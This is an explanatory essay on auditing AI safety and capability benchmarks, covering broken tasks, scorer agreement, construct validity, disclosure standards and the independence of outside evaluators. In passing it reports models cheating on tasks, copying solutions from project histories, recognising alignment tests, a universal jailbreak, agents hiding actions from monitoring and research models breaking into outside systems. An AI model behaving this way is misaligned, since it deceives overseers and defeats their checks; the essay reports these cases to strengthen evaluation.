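If a model's scores rise only on the tests that decide its release, an evaluator has reason to distrust those tests. Finding out what is wrong with them takes an audit. An auditor can work through seven steps:

1. State the exact claim that someone is making from the number.
2. Inspect the tasks.
3. Test the scorer.
4. Read transcripts of the runs.
5. Rerun the test under changed conditions.
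6. Test construct validity.
7. Check whether the published report discloses enough for a reader to judge the claim.

The order of the steps matters because a fault at one step can make later steps pointless. For example, if a task is impossible to solve, there is no reason to measure how consistently graders mark it.

### Stating the claim

Suppose a developer reports that its model refused 490 of 500 harmful requests. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) analyzes cases like this with a three-part scheme from measurement research. The data are the 500 results, the claim is what someone concludes from them, and the warrant is the assumption that connects the data to the claim.

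Reporting that a model refused 98% of 500 test requests requires almost no assumptions, but concluding from this that the model is safe to offer to the public requires several. The requests would have to resemble those of real attackers, the scorer would have to recognise a refusal, attackers would have to give up after one attempt, and the ten failures would have to be fairly harmless. An auditor who writes the claim out in full can see which of these assumptions to check.

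Sometimes this step is enough to reject a claim. One of METR's objections to Anthropic's staff survey was that an answer of "less than 50% likely" can't support a claim of very low risk.

### Inspecting the tasks

The best-documented audits of tasks are of coding benchmarks. In SWE-bench, from 2023, a model has to fix a bug described in a real report from a public software project. Hidden tests, mostly written by the project's own programmers, check whether the fix works. In 2024 OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and kept the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Scores on this version became a standard part of model announcements.

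The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of whether the models or the test caused the remaining failures. The audit covered 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any problem they flagged. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems.

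In about 36% of the audited problems, the tests require a detail that the problem never mentions. One set of tests checks for a function called "get_annotation", so a working solution that uses any other name fails. In another 19%, the tests check for features that the problem doesn't describe. For example, one problem describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests cover three bugs.

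The faulty problems make up about 16% of the full 500. If no model could solve them honestly and the other problems were all sound, the highest honest score would be about 84%. A model that scored 80.9% would then be close to the maximum, even though its score suggests that it fails a fifth of the time.

OpenAI audited only problems that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% isn't an error rate for the whole benchmark. This choice also made the audit unlikely to catch tests that are too lenient, since models tend to pass those.

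#### Two more benchmarks with faulty tasks

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited that too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Human engineers, five per task, judged 249 tasks broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

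*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes a separate audit of the whole set, which estimated that 15 to 24% of tasks are unsolvable. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because OpenAI also counted tasks whose tests accept incomplete solutions.

The best model scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro. If the 34.1% of tasks that the engineers counted as broken were impossible, no model could have scored above 66%. By their count, the best model must have passed at least 105 broken tasks, perhaps because of lenient tests, good guesses about unstated requirements or earlier exposure to the answers. Broken tasks can therefore raise or lower a score, so an auditor has to inspect both successes and failures.

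Mathematics benchmarks have similar problems. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, Epoch AI released a new version in June. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones, together 42% of the original 350. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's blog post, reports that all scores rose but the models' rankings stayed broadly the same. If so, the old version was still reasonable for comparing models, even though it measured each model's ability poorly.

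#### Why this matters for safety

These benchmarks measure capability, but people also use the results to make safety decisions. OpenAI uses capability results in decisions under its Preparedness Framework and says that flawed evaluations can misrepresent the case for a model's safety. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, added SWE-bench Pro to its public dashboard partly to "ground AI safety discussions", according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

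Tests of dangerous capability can have the same faults, since many use a program to check whether an agent has completed a technical task. ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark in the Hugging Face incident, contained impossible tasks.

The consequences are worse in safety testing because impossible tasks make a model look less dangerous. Suppose a company would add safeguards once a model solved 80% of a set of hacking tasks, but 16% of the tasks were impossible. A model that solved 95% of the solvable tasks would score just under 80%, so the company would not add the safeguards. It would also have less reason to look for the error than if the same error had made its coding product look bad.

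### Testing the scorer

An auditor can start by giving the scorer responses whose correct marks are obvious. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a review of ten agent benchmarks that found flawed tasks in seven. In one case, agents that did nothing passed 38% of a set of airline-booking tasks. A do-nothing agent is an especially useful check on safety tests because it would get a perfect score on any test that counts only harmful actions.

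For answers that need judgement, the usual check is to compare the scorer with human raters. The share of cases on which they agree can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. In this invented example, an AI scorer and a person each label 1,000 responses:

| | Person says harmful | Person says harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer says harmful | 10 | 40 |
| Scorer says harmless | 40 | 910 |

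They agree on 92% of the responses, but the scorer has missed 40 of the 50 that the person considers harmful. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for the agreement one would expect by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Each rater calls 5% of the responses harmful. If they did so at random, they would agree 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). They actually agree 92% of the time, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

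Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two fixed raters who sort every response into categories. Fleiss' kappa does the same for three or more raters. Krippendorff's alpha also handles missing ratings and graded scales, where a disagreement between 4 and 5 is less serious than one between 1 and 5.

Caban cites a study that compared several automated scorers with two human raters. A program that looked for matching text agreed with the raters barely more than chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.05. A single AI judge reached 0.57, and a panel of three AI judges reached 0.43. The two raters agreed with each other at 0.84. Adding more AI judges may not help if they make similar mistakes.

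Caban proposes a minimum kappa of 0.70 for safety scoring and 0.80 for scores that decide whether a company can release a model. Standards like these would be an improvement, but a release decision also requires knowing how often the scorer misses harmful responses and how often it raises false alarms. Two scorers that differ in which error they make can have the same kappa, but only missed harmful responses make a model look safer than it is.

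The human sample also has to be large enough. In a demonstration benchmark on teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues found that their AI scorer gave exactly the same mark as an expert on 77% of 30 responses. With so few responses, the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 90%.

#### Long agent runs

Scoring errors build up when a judge assesses every step of a long run. If an AI judge is right about each step of a 32-step attack 98% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will be right about all 32 steps 52% of the time. False alarms build up in the same way. A monitor that wrongly flags one harmless action in 200 would flag about 63% of harmless 200-action runs.

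A program that checks only the final result, such as whether the agent retrieved the flag, avoids this problem. But it can't detect cheating, which is one reason to read transcripts as well.

Errors also combine across the stages of an evaluation. If a simulated customer gives an agent the wrong information at the start, even a perfect scorer will score the wrong task. Caban suggests multiplying the validity of the tasks, the simulation and the scoring to get an upper limit on the validity of the whole evaluation. Stages that preserve 70%, 80% and 75% of the valid signal would together preserve at most 42%.

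Caban describes this formula as a heuristic and could not fill in the scoring term for any of the five set-ups examined, which come from four benchmarks. Three of the benchmarks score with a single fixed rule, so there is no second rater to compare against. The fourth uses an AI grader for part of its scoring, but nobody has published a comparison of that grader with human raters. The formula illustrates how three fairly good stages can produce a poor test, but it cannot yet be used to calculate how poor the test is.

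### Reading transcripts

A transcript can show that a score is misleading. The agent may have failed because a tool crashed or because it refused the task, or it may have succeeded by finding the answer instead of working it out. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' edit histories.

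OpenAI found that its model GPT-5.2 had drawn on information from its training to solve a problem in SWE-bench Verified. The problem was one of 31 that the model had solved even though the company considered them almost impossible. Its tests require a setting that the problem doesn't clearly ask for, but the model's reasoning named the setting and correctly identified the software version that introduced it.

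OpenAI then tested three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for similar contamination. It had GPT-5 question them about each problem for up to 15 turns to try to elicit details they should not have been trained on. A separate AI judge checked that GPT-5's questions had not given the answers away. All three models could reproduce the original fix or specific wording for at least some problems. OpenAI no longer reports SWE-bench Verified scores.

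Auditors can't read every transcript of a large evaluation, but they can read a random sample to put an upper limit on how common a problem is. If an auditor reads 60 randomly chosen transcripts of successful runs and finds no cheating, then cheating probably occurs in less than about 5% of all successful runs, provided the auditor would recognise it.

AI models can read far more transcripts than people can, but an auditor needs to check their evidence. Caban had three AI models classify 55 research papers and quote a sentence from the paper to support each answer. Between 8% and 10% of the quotations did not appear in the paper. An auditor who uses AI models should require exact quotations and check every one with a simple text search.

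### Rerunning under changed conditions

An auditor learns the most by changing the test in ways that shouldn't affect the result if the claim is true. For example, if a developer claims that its model refuses to help with weapons, the model should still refuse when the auditor rewords the request or asks in the middle of a long conversation. But if the claim covers only a fixed set of prompts, rewording them tests something the developer never claimed.

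Formatting alone can change a result. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared some of its results with those of HELM, a large Stanford benchmark project. Only HELM had shown the models sample answers first. On ten benchmarks the two sets of rankings mostly agreed, with an average correlation of 0.74. On four benchmarks that require answers in exactly the right form, the correlation was only 0.25. These correlations are very rough because the comparison covered just three models, but Desai and colleagues considered the problem serious enough to exclude the four benchmarks from their analysis.

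The simulated people in a test can also affect its results. In a study that Caban cites, an agent's success rate on customer-service tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which AI model simulated the customer. Agents also appeared worse at hard tasks and better at moderately difficult ones than they did in tests with real people.

After several reruns, an auditor can report the range of results instead of a single number. If a model refuses between 91% and 98% of harmful requests under all reasonable conditions, there is good support for a claim that it refuses at least 90% of them, but not for a claim that it is safer than a rival that refuses 95%.

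### Testing construct validity

A benchmark with sound tasks and an accurate scorer may still measure something other than what its name suggests. Auditors can look for four kinds of evidence about what it measures.

Content evidence concerns whether the tasks cover the whole construct. Caban cites an analysis that compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the capabilities that matter under the EU's AI Act. The tendency to make things up and reliable performance accounted for more than 90% of the relevant coverage. No questions covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development, which are the abilities most relevant to losing control of AI.

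Convergent evidence is agreement between different tests of the same construct. Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety, and grouped the benchmarks by what they are supposed to measure. After dropping eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or were too sensitive to formatting, they compared how the rest ranked the models. Capability benchmarks in the same group mostly gave similar rankings. But for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, the correlations between benchmarks in the same group were often close to zero or negative. A developer could therefore change its model's ranking for refusal by choosing a different refusal benchmark.

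Discriminant evidence concerns whether a test is distinct from tests of other things. In one question from BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must answer who is strong. The correct answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might an unbiased model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlates more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). This weakness is serious because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

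Predictive evidence shows whether a score forecasts what happens later or outside the test. Safety evaluation has few worked examples. The closest is the virology troubleshooting test. o3 beat most experts on it, but the test proved a poor guide to how much chatbots helped novices in the 2025 laboratory trial. A developer could collect better evidence by recording each model's attack success rate before release and comparing it with the number of serious jailbreaks that outsiders find in the following six months.

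#### Do safety scores just track capability?

Ren and colleagues had already raised concern about discriminant validity in their 2024 paper "Safetywashing". As Desai and colleagues recount, they found that many safety benchmarks rank models in much the same way as a general capability score does. A developer could report progress on safety on such a benchmark just by making its model more capable.

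The 2026 results partly support this. Several groups of safety benchmarks, including those for ethics and bias, correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another. Benchmarks for refusal and over-refusal were exceptions. Models that refused more harmful requests tended to do worse on tests of over-refusal, as one would expect if the benchmarks work as intended.

A safety benchmark can be valid even if its scores correlate with capability. A model has to understand a disguised request before it can recognise it as harmful, so more capable models may actually be safer in this respect. A benchmark is more useful for judging safety work if it can also distinguish a model with good safeguards from an equally capable one without them.

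In one analysis of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, Desai and colleagues also found that sharing a format (such as multiple choice or free answers marked by an AI judge) predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as measuring the same concept did. Two refusal benchmarks marked by the same AI judge may therefore agree because of the judge. Agreement between tests with different formats is much stronger evidence that they measure the same concept.

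The weak correlations are somewhat hard to interpret. The researchers had to assign many of the concept labels themselves, because the benchmarks' own descriptions were often vague. A model can also be biased about gender without being biased about religion, so two good bias benchmarks could disagree. This is a reason to give benchmarks narrower names, and it doesn't justify treating their scores as interchangeable.

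#### The HarmBench audit

HarmBench is a set of 400 prompts designed to get a model to do something harmful. HELM Safety, a public leaderboard from Stanford, averages HarmBench results with those of four other benchmarks. Stewart and colleagues tested whether HarmBench measures one property, the tendency to refuse harmful requests. Three other datasets on the leaderboard seem intended to measure the same property, but models pass 92 to 94% of their items on average, which leaves too little variation to analyse. The pass rate on HarmBench is lower, at 67%.

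The audit used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty at the same time. A standard version of the formula is:

chance of passing = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability to refuse, b is the difficulty of the item and a is how sharply the item separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty passes half the time. If a single ability explains the results, one θ per model should be enough to predict which items it passes.

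Stewart and colleagues had results for 81 models on 398 items. They hid a fifth of the results, fitted the formula to the rest and tried to predict the hidden ones. They repeated the test with three abilities for each model instead of one, matching the three types of prompt in HarmBench: direct requests, requests within a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The best one-ability version gave the true results a typical probability of about 72%, compared with 77% for the three-ability version. The three-ability version predicted better in all five random splits of the data.

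Copyright prompts differed most from the others. Whether a model reproduces a protected text depends heavily on whether it memorised the text during training, not just on how readily it refuses. When the researchers removed these prompts, separating direct requests from contextual ones still helped slightly, raising the typical probability from about 75% to 76%. Reporting copyright separately and combining the rest would probably be good enough for many purposes.

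Combining all the prompts into one score can hide a large difference in safety. Suppose one model passes 20% of the 100 copyright prompts and 90% of the 298 others, while another passes 80% and 70%. Both would score about 72%, although the second model fails three times as many of the prompts about hacking, weapons and other harms.

Stewart and colleagues also checked for items that work differently depending on who developed the model. Two models with the same ability to refuse should have the same chance of passing an item, whoever made them. When they matched OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on overall ability, the two groups differed on 13 items. Only one of those differences remained after they matched the models on ability separately for each type of prompt.

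The drop from 13 items to one suggests that most of the apparent differences came from combining unlike prompts. It doesn't rule out real differences between the developers, because the separate ability estimates come from the same items and could absorb them. The sample also included only 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models, and models from the same company have a lot in common.

The conclusion that one ability isn't enough is much better supported, at least for these 81 models. It also depends on a strict scoring rule, under which a response passes only if both of HELM's AI judges give it full marks. The researchers haven't repeated the analysis with HarmBench's original scorer.

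### How common are these checks?

Most published benchmarks leave a lot for an auditor to do. In their January 2026 review of 210 safety benchmarks, Yu and colleagues found that only 38% base their definitions or proxies on an established framework, outside regulation or social standard. This helps explain why metrics with the same name can mean different things. They also found that only 34% of the benchmarks state which risks they leave out.

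The same review found that 68% of the benchmarks use single-turn interactions, in which the model gives one reply to one message. A model could pass all of these tests and still give in to a user who keeps pushing, or do harm over a long series of actions as an agent. Yu and colleagues classified the benchmarks by hand and regard their counts as indicative rather than precise.

Evaluation papers also often omit basic statistical checks. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review by Bean and colleagues in which only 16% of 445 papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Of the 55 papers on agent evaluation that Caban surveyed, 26 reported no measure of agreement that corrects for chance. Caban chose the papers to illustrate different kinds of failure, so the share in the whole field may be lower.

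Many benchmarks are also too easy for the best models. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a study of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 had high or very high saturation. A saturated safety benchmark can still show that a new model is unusually bad, but not which of several good models is safest.

### Checking what the report discloses

Most readers can't rerun a company's tests, so they depend on what the company publishes. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) presents a standard for judging whether a report on a new model gives them enough information. Its 28 criteria, in six groups, cover benchmarks of chemical and biological capability. Twenty-three experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies gave feedback during its development.

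| Group | What a reader can check |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | Which attacker and capability the test is about, what score would show that the capability is present or absent, and a sample question |
| Construction and scoring | How many questions there are, how the evaluators wrote the marking criteria and how well the graders agree |
| Elicitation | Which version of the model the testers used, which safeguards were on and how they tried to get the best performance |
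| Performance | The average or best result, its uncertainty, the number of runs and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | Who the human comparison group were and how they performed, or why there wasn't one |
| Interpretation | What the company concludes, what result would have changed its mind, how long it had to interpret the results before release and whether anyone disagreed |

A report gets one point for each criterion it fully meets and half a point for each it partly meets. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and AI graders, so a typical evaluation doesn't have to meet all 28.

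Suppose a report states that a model scored 45% on 48 virology questions and therefore lacks expert-level skill. STREAM gives an example in which the evaluators decide in advance that a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, would be strong evidence against such skill. With 48 questions, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so the model's true score is probably between 31% and 59%. The top of that range is just below 60%, so the claim narrowly holds.

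The conclusion would not hold if the safeguards had been on and the model had refused a third of the questions. It would also be much weaker if the company had chosen the 60% cut-off after seeing the result. STREAM recommends that reports include all of this information, so that a reader can check each possibility without access to the model.

The report itself has to include the information, even if the benchmark's designers have published it elsewhere. A company can leave out dangerous details if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and includes a statement from that body in the report. This seems a sensible compromise, though readers then have to trust the body.

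STREAM scores only reporting quality. McCaslin and colleagues point out that a report could meet the standard even if its tests were badly flawed, as long as it gave readers enough information to find the flaws. A high STREAM score is therefore not evidence that a model is safe. The standard also isn't sufficient for uplift trials or for red-teaming, in which testers freely try to attack a model. McCaslin and colleagues think extending the standard to other areas, such as cybersecurity, would be fairly easy.

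### What an audit cannot establish

An audit can show that a number supports a claim, but the claim may cover only a small part of what makes a model safe. In *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that passing a red-teaming exercise can't guarantee safety, because nobody can test every possible input and real users may behave very differently from the testers. She also notes that several models could each fall below a danger threshold and still exceed it when used together. Auditing each model's score separately would not reveal this.

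An audit of a metric also can't show that its threshold is in the right place. An auditor can check whether a model has crossed the threshold, but deciding how much risk is acceptable isn't a measurement problem. Kasirzadeh examined the first version of Anthropic's safety framework, which gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe. She argued that figures like these need a clear justification, since they involve judgements about the value of human life and about who gets to decide.

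Some faults leave no evidence for an auditor to find. A company that reports only its best run may have kept no records of the others, and a model may have seen a benchmark's answers in training even if it can't recite them.

Auditors also make mistakes, so a clean audit is weaker evidence than one that finds a fault. Three experts reviewed each problem in SWE-bench Verified before its release in August 2024. Eighteen months later, larger teams of reviewers found faults in dozens of the approved problems.

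## Who does the auditing, and how independent are they?

OpenAI itself organised both reviews of SWE-bench Verified. But a company has little reason to look for mistakes that make its model seem safer than it is, so outsiders usually have to find them. Their success depends on what the company lets them see and how freely they can report what they find.

### Four kinds of check

| Kind of check | Errors it can catch | Access it needs |
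|---|---|---|
| Developer's internal check | Scorer bugs, broken tasks, crashed runs | Raw logs and unreleased models, which the developer already has |
| Outside evaluation of a model | Weak elicitation, safeguards that fail against unfamiliar attacks | The unreleased model with and without safeguards, its written reasoning, enough time and computing budget |
| Outside review of the developer's evidence | Conclusions that the results don't support, misleading summaries | Raw logs, survey answers and a list of every run |
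| Full audit of practices | Unreported runs, missed incidents, gaps in monitoring | All of the above, plus staff interviews, incident records and records of decisions |

An outside evaluation covers only the version of the model that the evaluators receive. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, AISI found a universal jailbreak, a single attack that works on many different requests, after six hours of expert work on the model's safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own testers had confirmed this. But AISI couldn't properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The six-hour figure therefore applies to safeguards that OpenAI says it has since changed, and the claim that the released version is fixed depends on OpenAI's own testing.

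A reviewer of the developer's evidence can catch mistakes in it, as METR did with Anthropic's staff survey, but can't detect test runs that the developer leaves out.

Testing a finished model also misses what happens before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may come from models that a company uses only internally, and those risks depend partly on how well the company monitors the models.

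METR and Redwood Research had deeper access to OpenAI in a pilot from 21 July to 11 August 2026. Each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that with this access they found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. Any incident rate OpenAI calculated from monitored actions could have missed the hidden ones. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

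METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a broader exercise that comes closer to a full audit. Participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and to non-public information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, regardless of when models are released. However, METR needed the companies' approval to disclose non-public information.

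Without access like this, outsiders can't check incident counts. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz credits OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta with disclosing that their research models had compromised other organisations' systems, but notes that nobody outside the companies could have discovered or verified what happened. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California's attorney general alleges in a lawsuit that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" at OpenAI. An auditor would need OpenAI's incident records to verify that number.

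### Levels of assurance

Audits differ in how much the auditors take on trust. *Frontier AI auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this clear. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly describe the properties of one system. At higher levels, they test more of the company's statements and examine the whole organisation. At AAL-4, they could rule out any significant deception by the company.

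If a company claims that its model refuses 98% of harmful requests, an AAL-1 auditor might rerun the test and trust the company's word that the tested model is the one customers use. An AAL-2 auditor would see more internal records and could look for unreported runs. An AAL-4 auditor would also need to establish that the company hadn't altered those records or supplied a different model.

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It considers AAL-1 the peak of current practice, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible. It also recommends that auditors choose their own metrics instead of only validating the company's, and that findings lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold.

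#### Why would a company agree?

The proposed incentives are mostly commercial. Governments would require audits of the frontier AI they buy, with stricter requirements for uses such as health and defence. They would also decide whether insurers can exclude AI risks, and would require government suppliers to have explicit cover for those risks. Insurers that would have to pay for an AI disaster have a reason to want accurate audits.

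Procurement rules are weaker in this respect because they reward a company for having an audit even if the auditor was lenient. The paper therefore proposes regulating the auditors too, through accreditation and standard contract terms that prevent companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. It also proposes an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Auditors who followed best practice would get legal protection for good-faith work.

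### Is access enough?

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), from May, sets out what the company thinks an outside evaluation report should contain:

- The claim under test, which may be about a capability, a safeguard or a comparison between models.
- The content of the tasks.
- The exact system tested, including its tools, safeguards and "harness", the software that lets a model act over many steps.
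- The budget, including attempts, tokens, time and, where relevant, the expected cost per success.
- The methods used to bring out the model's abilities.
- The checks for cheating, refusals, leaked answers, broken tasks, evaluation awareness and sandbagging, and how confirmed cases changed the result.

The last item can change a result considerably. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, but lowered the estimate to about 6 after human reviewers found that the model had cheated on some tasks. In a test by Apollo Research, GPT-5.5 answered correctly even when it had a reason to underperform. But it showed moderate or stronger signs of recognising an alignment test in 52% of those samples, which makes its good behaviour less reassuring.

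These conditions are sensible, but nearly all of them apply to the evaluator. The playbook doesn't cover who should pay, how many days an evaluator needs or who controls publication. OpenAI does promise to share advice on getting the best performance from its models, and to share the models' reasoning where evaluators need it. It also asks capability evaluators to run at least a baseline test in Codex, its own coding agent, which guards against weak elicitation. Evaluators can still add other set-ups.

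Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) centers on the distinction between access and evidence. An evaluator may have a desk and a login at a company and still be unable to support any conclusion about its models. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people.

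Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced in November that six Apollo staff would work inside OpenAI for four months, examining whether models try to undermine the company's controls. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo as saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to tell whether models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it. If so, a finding of no evidence of subversion would mean very little.

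### Who pays, who chooses and who may publish

Evaluators can depend on a developer without receiving a fee, because the developer can refuse them access for future evaluations. METR takes no payment from AI companies beyond free use of their products, but it told readers that this free use and its work with non-public models give it an incentive to stay on cordial terms with the companies, NPR reports. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) took no compensation for its audit of Google DeepMind and refuses cash from frontier companies and their executives, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

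Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, also has a business relationship with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to companies. Days after that partnership, the AI Evaluator Forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 researchers and practitioners. The letter states that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developer. If the promotional work counts as significant, Accenture doesn't meet this condition.

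Developers currently choose their own evaluators and can decide the scope. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies have all the bargaining power and can almost dictate terms. The Forum's letter suggests embedding several organisations and letting them report where they disagree. This would make it harder for a company to rely on one friendly evaluator, though the company could still choose several friendly ones.

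Publication terms improved somewhat between the summer and November pilots, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. After the summer pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose that it had. Under the November terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo may also explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

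Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a team ran a safety test ten times and reported the best score. If OpenAI wouldn't confirm this and Apollo couldn't find the records, Apollo could only say that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

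#### Staff who move between the two sides

Only a few dozen organisations worldwide evaluate AI, and people with the right skills have often worked at AI companies or have friends there. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some of its staff on one project had close personal relationships with people at the companies. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) warn about assessors who still hold shares in a former employer or hope to work for a company they are assessing.

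A reply in the online discussion *why ai evaluation regimes are bad* compares this with financial regulation, where people who understand the industry have often worked in it. The commenter would rather criticise an evaluator's specific decisions than infer bias from its connections. That is fair to individuals, but much of the work is confidential, so outsiders often can't see those decisions. *Frontier AI auditing* recommends a waiting period for people moving in either direction, which would reduce conflicts of interest but also shrink an already small pool of auditors.

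Friendships can also form during an audit. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law quoted by Krywko, calls embedding auditors alongside employees a recipe for "cultural capture".

Employees also need to feel safe talking to auditors. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety, and two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes their account and says they broke its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One of the two says former colleagues are now afraid to speak, which could keep auditors from learning about unreported tests.

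### The comparison with financial audits

Koivula and Tlaie use the energy company Enron as a warning. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud. They also cite research showing that financial incentives systematically bias auditors' findings in favour of management. AI evaluators have less protection than financial auditors because they have no established profession, accreditation or supervisory board.

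The comparison with financial auditing is weaker on the technical side. A financial auditor works with settled accounting rules and can ask a bank to confirm a balance, but nobody keeps an independent record of what a model can do. A model, unlike a company's accounts, can also behave differently when it is being examined. And a financial audit still accurately describes the year it covered, whereas a developer may replace a model within weeks of its evaluation. It therefore makes more sense to copy the rules on independence than to expect the same certainty.

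Pooled funding could make auditors less dependent on their clients. Developers would pay into a common fund, and an independent body would choose and pay the auditors. If an evaluator gets half its income directly from one developer, a harsh report could cost it that income. Under pooled funding, it would lose nothing as long as the independent body ignored the developer's complaints.

Koivula and Tlaie point to a precedent from Germany. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It grew into the TÜV inspection system. The insurance probably helped, since members who shared the cost of explosions would want strict inspections. A fund for AI audits would lack that incentive if developers didn't share liability. If payments were voluntary, developers could also threaten to leave together, so a compulsory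 levy would protect auditors better.

### Do companies act on what outsiders find?

An audit can be independent and accurate without making a model any safer. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) examined 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. It extracted 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models and classified 211 of them as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might count as a credible safety hazard under developers' own frameworks.

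Of the 211 adverse findings, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance. For 154 of those 179 (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate response, such as a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company had publicly documented and explicitly attributed to the finding. Governments and other policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case led to binding action.

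The 86% doesn't mean that companies ignored 86% of the problems. A company that fixed a flaw without crediting the evaluator would count as not responding. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154, they would have acted on 57% of the significant findings instead of 14%. Some documented fixes may also not have worked. The study is much better evidence that outsiders usually can't tell whether a company has responded. (One of its researchers, Stephen Casper, also contributed to *Frontier AI auditing* and signed the Forum's letter, so he had already argued for more outside scrutiny.)

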